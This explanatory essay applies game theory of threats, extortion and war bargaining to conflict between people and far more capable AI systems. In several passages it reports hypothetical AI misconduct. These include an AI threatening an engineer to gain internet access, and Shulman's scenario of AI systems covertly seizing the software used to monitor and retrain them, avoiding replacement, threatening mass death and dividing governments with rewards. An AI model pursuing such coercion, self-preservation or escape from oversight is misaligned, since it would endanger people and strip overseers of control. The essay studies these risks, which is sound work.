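# Responding to threats from a far more capable adversary, and how AI advisors can help

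## Threats, warnings, offers and force

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where the speaker would not otherwise choose to cause that harm. The threatener is the party making the threat, and the target is the person, state or population facing it. Extortion is using a threat to obtain something the target would otherwise keep. Kidnappers, protection rackets, ransomware gangs and nuclear powers all make threats, and their targets have much the same options: give in, refuse, bargain or retaliate. The choice is harder when the threatener is far stronger, faster or better informed, as an army is compared with a village, or as a very capable AI system might be compared with the people who run it. AI systems could also advise the target on whether a threat is real and what complying would achieve.

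Much of the theory dates from the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the logic of threats in a 1956 article, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). Daniel Ellsberg lectured on blackmail in Boston in March 1959. Philosophers took up the subject after Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". More recently, Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, distinguished the conditions for extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

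A warning tells the target about harm that the speaker would do, or expects to happen, anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling used the word "threat" for both warnings and threats but distinguished between them. A country that says it will fight if attacked is describing its own incentives, but a driver who says he will ram any car that does not give way has no reason to do it, either before or after the other driver refuses. Schelling remarks in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had sat up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Going to war over Poland was different because Britain could have chosen not to.

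An offer is a proposal to make someone better off in return for something. It has the same logical form as a threat, in that one party will bring about a certain consequence if, and only if, the other does a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out the usual way to tell them apart, which is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with how things would normally stand. A robber is making a threat because his victim will be hurt if she keeps her wallet, and people who keep their wallets are not normally hurt. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who keeps her money gets no holiday, which leaves her where she was already.

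Retaliation is harming someone in response to their harmful or uncooperative act, in a way that leaves both sides somewhat worse off. People tend to see retaliation as legitimate but condemn extortion. Baumann thinks the reason is mainly practical, since the prospect of retaliation keeps others cooperative, which benefits most people, while extortion leaves most people worse off.

Force acts on a person's body or property and doesn't depend on any decision by that person. Police use force when they carry a protester away, and a threat when they say they will arrest her unless she moves. The two often go together, as in a prison, where walls and penalties for escape both keep prisoners inside. Nozick's account of coercion excludes direct force and requires the threat to succeed, meaning that the target must give up the action in question, partly because of what the threatener said. A target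 who refuses has therefore been threatened but not coerced in Nozick's sense, though she may still suffer the consequences.

### What counts as the default

All of these distinctions depend on what would otherwise have happened, and people disagree about that. In the best-known hard case, from Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. If the default is what usually happens, the slave loses nothing by declining, so the proposal is an offer. But the proposal is a threat if the default is what morality requires, which is no beating at all.

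When the predicted and moral defaults differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preference to decide every case, but then an employer who dismisses shirkers would count as a coercer, because workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Alan Wertheimer used the moral default. On his account, to threaten someone is to propose leaving them worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating a right. This gives the answer most people want about the slave, but it has more trouble with law enforcement, where the state coerces people and most of us think it is entitled to. A purely historical default does no better. Harry Frankfurt's counterexample, in the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026), is a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a less attractive offer.

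Rights can be in dispute. Suppose someone in a boat could safely rescue a drowning swimmer but demands an exorbitant sum to do it. If refusing to help would not violate the swimmer's rights, then on Wertheimer's view the person in the boat has made no threat, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises as a difficulty. Baumann discusses the reverse case, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion if an egoist would by default have walked past, but nearly everyone gains from these laws and few object to them.

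Between states there may be no agreed default. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default and saw the Soviet Union as breaking the norm, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's soil, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The post adds that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default was arguably nuclear war, and practically nothing counts as extortion compared with that. A related post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, argues that when two superpowers are in a contest neither can leave, the only thing that fundamentally matters is how credible each side's threats are to the other.

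A strong party can also change the default before it says anything. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute woman on an island whose only prospective employer offers her a pittance. The wage improves her position, so it looks like an offer. But if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive. The Stanford entry instead treats the interference with the boats as the coercion. Negotiators do something similar in words when they present a threat as a warning, saying that they personally would be happy to settle but cannot answer for their army or their president.

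For someone who has to answer a demand, the most useful default is a practical one, namely what the other party would do if it had no hope of getting anything. Baumann suggests something close to this, describing the default as what an agent would do if it were just maximizing its own utility. By this test, an owner who beats his slave out of habit and proposes to stop in exchange for something is making an offer, however monstrous. If he keeps up the beatings in order to get something for stopping, he is making a threat. The moral default is still the right one for deciding whom to blame, but the target can use the practical default to judge what her answer will encourage. A party that makes a good bargain attracts more trading partners, as Baumann points out, while one that gives in to extortion attracts more extortion.

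### Alice and Bob

In Baumann's basic example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The game has three steps. Alice decides whether to make the threat, Bob pays or refuses, and then Alice presses the button or doesn't. Assuming for now that Alice keeps her word if Bob pays, the game can end in four ways.

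| Ending | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

These numbers meet the conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. Alice does best if Bob pays. Bob would rather she had never made the threat than pay her. If she carries out the threat, both end up worse off than in the default.

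We can solve the game by starting at the end. Once Bob has refused, Alice can press the button and have $9,500, or walk away and have $10,000. If she cares only about money, she walks away. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can work out that he will refuse, so she gains nothing by making the threat. This reasoning assumes that both people are purely self-interested, know all this about each other, and will never meet again.

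Real threateners do collect money, so something must change the last step. It could be reputation. If Alice expects to threaten other people later, and a record of carrying out her threats is worth more than $500 to her, she will press the button after a refusal, so Bob does better to pay. It could also be commitment, a step that binds her to a later action so that others can rely on it. Suppose she deposits $600 with a third party who will keep it only if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, walking away now leaves her with $9,400 and pressing leaves her with $9,500. By making one of her own options worse, she has changed Bob's best reply from refusing to paying.

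Schelling explained why anyone would do this: "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". If the threat works, Alice gets her deposit back and never pays the $500. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the printed version of Ellsberg's lecture, lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit as Alice does, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (Ellsberg thought Hitler really was irrational).

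### When to give in

Bob seldom knows for certain what Alice will do, so he has to weigh probabilities. Five quantities matter:

- *p_r* is the probability of harm if he refuses;
- *p_c* is the probability of harm if he complies;
- *H* is the size of the harm;
- *D* is the cost of the demand;
- *F* is the expected cost of later demands that compliance invites.

Refusing has an expected cost of p_r × H. Complying costs D + F, plus whatever risk remains that the harm will come anyway, which is p_c × H. Bob should therefore comply only if

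**(p_r − p_c) × H > D + F.**

If Alice is sure to keep her word and nobody will make further demands, p_c and F are zero. Bob then compares p_r × $10,000 with $1,000, so paying makes sense if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press the button if he refuses. If there is also a 5% chance that she will press it even after he pays, and he expects $1,500 of further demands, the threshold rises to 30%. Of that, 25 points cover the $2,500 total cost of complying, and the other 5 account for the risk that remains after he pays.

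Ellsberg had reached the simpler version of this rule by 1959. His example was a New York bank teller who had received a note from a "little old lady" the previous December. She claimed in the note that she had a glass of acid and two men in the bank, and that somebody would get shot. The teller handed over $3,420. Casselman reconstructs the calculation in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, with a loss of 0 for resisting without punishment, 20 for complying, and 100 for resisting and being punished. The teller should give in if the probability of punishment is above 20/100, or one in five, which Ellsberg called the critical risk. This is the same inequality with p_c and F set to zero. The losses are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers one gamble to another, and they need not be money. They do have to be on one scale, and the mathematics doesn't determine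 how the teller should weigh an injury to his face against the loss of the bank's money.

The inequality covers a single decision after someone has already made a threat. It leaves out how a known policy affects whether anyone makes the threat at all. If Alice had been certain that Bob would refuse, she might not have threatened him, but no term in the formula includes that benefit. F counts only the later demands that paying this one would bring.

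### Four kinds of advantage

"Far more capable" can mean several things, and they enter Bob's calculation at different points.

H rises with the threatener's power to do harm. If Alice could destroy $1,000,000 of Bob's wealth instead of $10,000, and p_c and F were still zero, a demand for $1,000 would be worth paying whenever p_r was above 0.1%. A very powerful threatener therefore needs very little credibility to extract a small concession. But Schelling noticed that a threat can be so out of proportion to the offence that the target does not believe it, in which case p_r falls as H rises.

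Safety from retaliation matters through its effect on p_r. A threatener who has nothing to fear from the target, the target's allies or the police can carry out the threat without losing much, and the target knows it. Baumann suspects that retaliation, including prosecution, is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in ordinary life.

A threatener who can predict the target is better able to choose whom to threaten and how much to demand. The target usually cannot predict the threatener in return. Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the father of a kidnapped boy will not get far by asking himself what ransom he would settle for if he were the kidnapper. But a threatener who can foresee a refusal has less reason to make the threat. Baumann reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see that the worse predictor's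 commitments are genuine. He regards the wider question of who gains from better prediction as open.

An adversary who can persuade can change what the target believes about any of the five quantities and about the default. The teller in New York saw a colourless liquid in a water glass. His decision depended on how likely he thought it was to be acid, regardless of whether it was.

A threatener can have some of these advantages and lack the others. In another of Baumann's cases, terrorists hold an American journalist and want $1 million. They have complete power over one person, but they are weaker than the United States in almost every other respect and more exposed to retaliation. He also imagines an AI system that tells an engineer on the project to connect it to the internet. If he refuses, it says, it will find some other way to take over the world and then kill him. Such a system might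 predict and persuade far better than any human, but it cannot hurt the engineer yet, and he may be able to destroy it. If he can, Baumann thinks the threat plainly fails. He also doubts that the system could credibly commit to carrying out the threat, since after taking over it would have no further reason to punish anyone. Still, his hunch is that a superintelligence could get most people to give in if they had not prepared for it.

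## When a stronger party threatens instead of taking

An army that could storm a town will often send an ultimatum first. Fighting kills soldiers, uses up supplies, and may ruin what the army came for, so the army can be better off accepting most of the town's wealth than fighting for all of it. The town also gains if it keeps more than it could expect to have left after a battle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen at all, when both sides know beforehand that fighting will be wasteful and could agree on the probable result instead.

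### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning. Whoever wins, each side also loses 5 from the fighting itself. The stronger side can therefore expect 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 from a fight, and the weaker side can expect 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. Both do better with any split that gives the stronger side more than 85 and the weaker side more than 5, so a settlement will leave the weaker side with between 5 and 15. The splits that both sides prefer to a fight make up the bargaining range, which is 10 wide because settling avoids their combined loss of 10 from fighting.

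More generally, if *q* is the stronger side's chance of winning, *a* its cost of fighting and *b* the weaker side's cost, the weaker side keeps between

**100(1 − q) − b and 100(1 − q) + a.**

Fearon shows that a range like this always exists under three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can split the prize in any proportion. Where they settle within the range depends on who can hold out. If the stronger side can make one final demand, it will ask for just under 95, since the weaker side expects only 5 from refusing.

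Whether the stronger side would fight depends on how much of the prize it already holds. If the weaker side holds all of it, the stronger side gains 85 by attacking, so an ultimatum is closer to a warning than a threat. In the previous section's inequality, p_r is then close to 1 and H is 95, so the weaker side should give up anything less than 95 if that would end the matter. But suppose the stronger side already holds 90 and demands another 3. A fight would leave it with 85 on average, so if the weaker side refuses, the stronger side does better to do nothing. To make this demand believable, it needs a reputation to protect or a way to bind itself, just as Alice did.

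### What happens as the gap widens

The top row of this table is Fearon's own example, an even match. The other rows apply the same formula to increasingly unequal matches.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Weaker side's cost of fighting | What the weaker side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30 to 70 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 0 to 6 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
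| 99.9% | 0.1 | 5 | 0 to 0.2 |

The figures stop at zero because the weaker side can't give up more than the whole prize, though a stronger side might also demand the weaker side's labour. Once the stronger side is nearly certain to win, the weaker side can hope to keep at most a share roughly equal to the losses the stronger side would suffer by fighting. The weaker side's own losses from fighting don't improve the best settlement it could get, and they make it willing to accept a worse one.

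How expensive a war is depends on the value of the prize. A trillion-dollar war is expensive if it wins a province but cheap if it wins a planet, so an adversary with very large ambitions may accept losses that would deter an ordinary state.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the disparity in power grows. On the formula above, a bargain with the ants still exists, but it is worth so little that nobody would bother to negotiate it.

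### Disagreement about strength

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the weaker side in the 90% example thinks it has a 30% chance of winning rather than 10%. It then expects 25 from fighting, but the stronger side will not leave it more than 15.

Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in Northeast Asia than Russia did. If Japan had boasted about the quality of its army, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

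Uncertainty about costs can also lead to war. Suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether fighting would cost the weaker side 5 or only 1. If the cost is 1, the weaker side will fight if left with less than 9. The stronger side can leave it 9 and be sure of getting 91. Or it can leave it 5, which gets the stronger side 95 if the weaker side's cost is high, but leads to a war worth an expected 85 if the cost is low. The tougher demand is better for the stronger side if it thinks the chance of the high cost is above 60%. If fighting cost the stronger side nothing, the threshold would be only 20%. Fearon proves more generally that there is always some risk of war once the side making the demand has a low enough cost of fighting. A wider gap in power can therefore make the stronger side more willing to risk war, as well as leading it to demand more.

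Goldstein expects information problems to be especially bad between humans and AI systems. A multiple-choice benchmark score can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, and humans and AI systems have never fought a war that either side could learn from. Engineers cannot read a system's plans from its code, and the system may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it. He concedes that both sides might be equally unsure and could still agree on the odds. But he argues that they may disagree, because AI systems may weigh evidence in unfamiliar ways and many people may keep assuming that an AI is a tool, and people who are certain that humans would win have no reason to offer anything.

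### Shifting power

Two sides can agree on their relative strength and still fight if it is about to change. Suppose humans and an AI system are dividing 100 units this year and another 100 next year, and a war this year would decide who gets both. Humans have a 60% chance of winning now but would have only a 10% chance next year. Each side would lose 5 units by fighting.

- If humans fight now, they expect 0.6 × 200 − 5 = 115.
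- If they keep the peace, the most they can get this year is 100. Next year the system only has to leave them 5, so their total is at most 105.

Humans therefore attack, even though both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans all of this year's 100 and 20 of next year's. Humans would have had 120 instead of 115, and the system would have had 80 instead of the 75 it expects from a war. But next year the system will have no reason to hand over 20 when 5 is enough.

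This is a commitment problem, which Fearon uses to explain preventive war. On his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Germany's leaders in 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia could demand in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in the balance of power between humans and AI. More data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly do the work of improving AI. He worries most about sudden jumps, because rational parties can sometimes bargain through gradual change. A system that foresees a human attack also has a reason to strike first.

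Sometimes a concession itself gives the stronger party more power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining over whether an AI system may improve itself or whether humans may keep an off-switch. This danger raises F, the target's expected loss from later demands. D may be small when the demand is for a few islands or a little more access to computers, but F can be enormous if conceding makes the next demand harder to refuse.

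### Indivisible goods

The third possible cause of failure is a prize that the two sides cannot split. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not easily share. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can usually pay compensation or offer concessions on other issues. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts.

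In the 90% example, a lottery that gave the weaker side a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize would be worth 10 to it, twice as much as fighting. But the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and the loser might fight anyway. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem and not a separate cause.

Goldstein puts more weight on the lack of focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. Human armies have sometimes spared cities, respected a river as a boundary or refrained from using gas, partly because the enemy could answer in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside our cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that shows restraint alone gets nothing, so neither will hold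 back without some reason to expect the other to do so too. This argument mainly concerns how destructive a war would become, which is H in the target's calculation.

To address these causes, he suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems physical territory, possibly in Antarctica. He also favours giving the systems property and contract rights, so that both sides would lose more trade by fighting.

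None of this yields a forecast. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's argument gives reasons to think bargaining between humans and AI would be unusually fragile, but no estimate of how often it would fail.

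### Why a superintelligence might hold back

Some systems that people worry about would be much stronger than the ones Goldstein considers. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks what would restrain a superintelligence that no government could punish. Thompson imagines a system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, which the system can buy or steal.

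In Thompson's starting case, governments are still strong enough to punish theft. The system buys its zinc as long as people would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, because only then does it expect punishment. Thompson then considers three harder cases without this protection.

**Rivals that people can flee to.** Several equally strong systems each control an area, and people can move some of their zinc production from one to another. A system can steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing brings in 100 this year and 20 in each later year, after people have left, while skimming brings in 60 every year. Stealing gains the system 40 now and loses it 40 every year afterwards. It will skim if it values a given amount next year at least half as much as the same amount today. In Thompson's notation the condition is

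**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,**

where S is the yield from stealing, s the lower yield in the years after a theft, T the yield from skimming, and δ the value today of one unit received next year. People must be able to leave, and the rival must take less than the thief would. Thompson suggests reasons why it might, such as having less use for zinc, but this is an assumption about the rival. Competition by itself doesn't guarantee it.

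**One system with a lasting stake in human output.** If the systems collude, or one of them defeats the rest, people have no rival system to move to. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in the country's prosperity. If a system takes everything this year, people will produce less next year, so a patient system taxes them instead. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now low because people have lost the incentive to produce. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

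**A system that trades on credit.** In the last case the system can take goods only once, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. Thompson's model comes from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. Their refusal to produce more is believable because they would lose any surplus. The system can look for zinc elsewhere, or pay these people in advance for zinc they will produce later. If the zinc is worth 50 to it after payment and its best alternative is worth 30, it will pay in advance as long as it values later goods at least 60% as much as present ones.

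| Situation | If the system is patient enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that people can flee to | It takes a moderate share every year | It takes everything once, and people flee to a rival that takes less |
| One system with a lasting stake | It taxes people every year | It takes everything, then takes whatever little they go on to make |
| Trade on credit | It pays in advance | It ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

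Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse from each case to the next. People do have less protection each time, losing first the power to punish, then the ability to leave, and finally the system's interest in their future output. But their payoffs don't follow the same order. A patient system leaves people equally well off whether or not it has rivals, and losing the ability to leave hurts them only if the system is impatient. In the credit case, a patient system pays the full price, which gives people their highest payoff in the model. Even being ignored leaves them better off than being taxed. Payoffs in separate games are not strictly comparable, but the credit case looks bleak mainly because of what Thompson assumes about power.

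He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient. He also warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term could make a powerful system more predatory, though some researchers hope it would make such systems less inclined to seek power.

This conclusion depends heavily on human output being worth having. Thompson argues that it is, because of comparative advantage. Even a system better than people at making zinc may have more valuable uses for its computing power, and so leave the zinc to them. But people also take up land and energy. If machines on the same land would produce more zinc than the people living there, a patient system has a reason to clear the land, and its patience no longer protects anyone.

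Thompson discusses a system that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, if they could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough. They would still need to offer something it wanted. He also accepts that a system with a lasting stake might enslave people, but argues that it would feed them, educate them and give them medical care to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them. That is a reason to expect that people would survive and that the system would show some restraint, though their lives would hardly be good.

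### What a settlement would be worth

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, thinks that AI systems with goals unlike ours would probably compromise. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, he argued that rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate usually lose more and risk more by going to war than by trading. He thinks this is true largely regardless of the parties' values, since economists routinely model people as having entirely separate goals without predicting that they will fight. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses game theory and evolutionary biology to reach a similar conclusion, predicting that such systems will cooperate with people or avoid them. An online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's more pessimistic paper.

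A settlement could be terrible for humans even if Barnett is right that both sides would prefer one. Once a system is almost certain to win, the bargaining range leaves people with at most what the system would lose by eliminating them, which may not be enough to live on. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone alive today would need more than 6 million square kilometres, or about 4% of the world's land. Farming currently uses about a third of the world's land. If the system would lose less in a war than by giving up that much land and the energy that goes with it, it has no selfish reason to agree to a settlement.

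A minimum need can also remove the bargaining range. Suppose people need 20 of the 100 to survive, and the stronger side, with its 90% chance of winning, will leave them at most 15. A share of 15 is then worth no more to them than nothing, so they do better to fight for their 10% chance of everything. Fearon's result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average. The system might still reach a settlement with some of the people, who could live on 15 if the others got nothing.

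In the most hopeful case, a very capable system would eventually have so much that it could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources. This is more plausible late in its expansion than at the start, when it and humanity would be using the same planet and every delay would slow its growth. People would get better terms by bargaining earlier, while they could still win a fight or inflict heavy losses. But the deal would have to last after the system became strong enough to get away with offering much less.

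## How a minority can coerce a whole population

A minority too weak to defeat everyone could still get its way by keeping the others from acting together. About 200 governments would each have to decide whether to give in, and none can speak for the rest. Thompson and Goldstein both treat humanity as a single party that can punish, trade or fight.

### Why a majority should normally win

Suppose AI systems with goals opposed to ours control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. People could form 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do, all 100 parties should end up with equal shares, and people will keep 99% of the total.

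Jessica Taylor made this argument, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano spelled out its premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). For any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, the premise holds that a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't imply spying. For example, if an AI system can get rich by trading shares, people with an equally good AI system can do the same.

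Christiano thinks the assumption is mostly true, but he lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people may not be able to build very capable AI systems that work for them, in which case they couldn't match what a hostile system does. Four of the others matter more for threats.

People are physically fragile. An AI system that doesn't need food or clean air can threaten the ecosystems people depend on, and people can't make the same threat in return. Machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure. Christiano thinks that in the extreme, people could be put into storage and revived later, but he says this almost certainly won't be necessary.

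If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can also defeat it by persuading the owner to want something else. Christiano considers persuasion easier to defend against than physical attack, because people could restrict their conversations to carefully controlled settings, though they might not be willing to live like that.

A reckless minority can take risks with things that everyone shares. If 1% of people don't much mind whether the world is destroyed, they can threaten to destroy it, and the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat. Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much, because it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. On deliberate threats, he replies that a majority can stop a minority. But he agreed with a reader that people who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage.

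Finally, people care about the short term. Someone who wants to live out the next forty years in peace may give up influence over the distant future to do so. Christiano thinks this might give AI systems a one-time advantage but wouldn't change the basic dynamics.

His estimates concern shares of long-run influence, but someone facing a threat also has to count the people who would die this year. An exception that barely affects the distant future can therefore still make H very large. His reply about stopping the minority also assumes that the majority can notice the danger, agree what to do and act before the harm arrives. Coup plotters have often succeeded by preventing this. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

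### Shulman's scenario

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, describes how AI systems might coerce the world. His scenario begins after the systems have taken over the computers they run on, including the software people use to monitor and retrain them. People may not know this has happened, and may think everything is going well.

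If the systems can safely wait, they don't need to threaten anyone. People will go on building automated factories and armies, and one day the armies will stop obeying orders. The systems would act sooner only if waiting were risky, perhaps because newer models might replace them or someone might find them out.

AI systems that move early are exposed, because people can still destroy their data centres, which are large and easy to find. So the systems show that they could kill most of the world's population and demand that governments leave them alone while they build machines that can survive without us. Shulman calls this a "starting bargaining position". He doesn't think the threat would be enough to take over everything, but it could hold off many of the countermeasures governments would otherwise use.

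Patel objected that governments would surely see where this was leading and would rather lose most of their people than lose all power to the AI. Shulman replied that they would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. As with Stalin's demand for the Finnish islands, D looks small but F may be enormous, because governments would be giving up the time when they could still fight.

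Shulman adds three ways to divide the target:

- The systems could start a harm that takes effect slowly and protect only those who surrender, while everyone else watches.
- They could offer technology to countries that have fallen behind, in exchange for labour, data centres and factories. A government that refuses has to worry that a rival will accept.
- They could threaten to kill individual leaders, who would then have a personal reason to give in.

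The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a historical example. The Spaniards were too few to win by themselves, but they attracted groups that resented Aztec rule, and these allies made up most of the army that overthrew the empire. The Spaniards later subjugated the allies as well. An AI system might need fewer allies if it could make their weapons more effective.

Shulman's argument doesn't depend on any single method. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale with propaganda, he answered that people resist persuasion and that none of these tools is a "magic weapon". He also expects the AI systems to be most vulnerable early on, while they depend on identifiable data centres and human supply chains. But mutual destruction may not deter them, because they may not care about losing individual copies as long as some survive with enough equipment to rebuild industry,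 though rebuilding it would take extremely advanced technology.

The scenario assumes the hardest step has already happened, since it begins after AI systems have secretly defeated the people overseeing them. Shulman considers this step very difficult, because training would keep pushing the systems to give answers that people rate highly, and those would include evidence of the plot. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover by any route, not just this one, at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

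*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The systems Shulman describes need to make threats only in the first case. Once people have no way to regain control, the systems don't need their cooperation, and only preparations made beforehand can help.

### Ten states

Suppose a threatener makes a demand of ten states. If fewer than seven comply, each of the ten suffers a harm of 10, including those that complied. A state loses 2 by complying. Assume for now that the threatener always does what it says and that F is zero.

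Each state's best choice depends on how many of the other nine comply.

| Other states that comply | Loss from complying | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 12 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 or more | 2 | 0 |

A state should comply only if exactly six others do. If five or fewer others comply, a state that complies loses 2 and suffers the harm anyway. If seven or more others comply, they have already prevented the harm. So p_r − p_c is 1 when a state's choice determines whether the harm occurs, and 0 otherwise.

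This gives two stable outcomes. If nobody complies, no state gains by complying alone, and the ten lose 100 in total. If exactly seven comply, none of the seven will drop out, because everyone would then suffer the harm, and none of the other three has a reason to join. The total loss is only 14. There are 120 possible groups of seven, and every state would prefer to be outside the group.

States that can't talk to each other have to guess whether their own choice will be decisive, which happens when exactly six of the other nine comply. If each of the others is equally likely to comply or refuse, the chance of this is about 16%. Complying then prevents an expected loss of 1.6 but brings a certain loss of 2, so a state should refuse. The chance of being decisive peaks at 27%, when each of the others has a two-thirds chance of complying. If complying meant losing 3 instead of 2, no state guessing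 in this way would comply, though each would lose 10 if the threatener carried out the threat.

The three states that refuse could each make side payments totaling 1.4 to the seven that comply, so that all ten lose 1.4. This matters most if the threatener might be bluffing. If it has a 17% chance of carrying out the threat, the ten states' expected total loss from refusing is 17, which is worse than the 14 they lose if seven comply. No state will accept a loss of 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.7, but it will accept a loss of 1.4.

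If the states decide one at a time and in public, the first three can refuse, knowing that the remaining seven will have to comply to prevent the harm. Each state therefore has a reason to commit early. But if four commit to refusing at the same moment, only six are left to comply, and everyone suffers the harm.

The threatener could approach seven governments separately and tell each one, in confidence, that the other six have agreed. A government that believes this should comply, and if all seven believe it, the claim comes true. The governments could protect themselves by telling each other what they have heard, but secrecy also makes it easier to break a promise to refuse. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but only the United States and Britain have kept to it.

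**Rewards.** If the threatener offers six states 2.1 each for complying, all six gain by accepting, whatever anyone else does. One of the remaining four then has a reason to comply without a reward, since complying saves it 8. The threatener gets seven states to comply for a total of 12.6. Shulman's combination of threats and rewards would work in much the same way, because the threatener has to reward only the first few states to join.

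If the threatener spares states that surrender and harms only those that refuse, each state loses 2 by complying and 10 by refusing, whatever the others do. All ten therefore comply. Together they lose 20 instead of 14, and the threatener gains three more states. A threatener that can choose exactly whom to hurt is therefore much more dangerous to a divided population.

Any bloc of four states that can bind itself to refuse can make the demand impossible to meet. If the threatener would lose by carrying out its threat, and learns of the bloc in time, it may never make the threat. Mutual defence pledges can work the same way. But if the threatener carries out the threat anyway, the four have brought a harm of 10 on six other states that might have preferred to comply.

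### Does splitting the target help?

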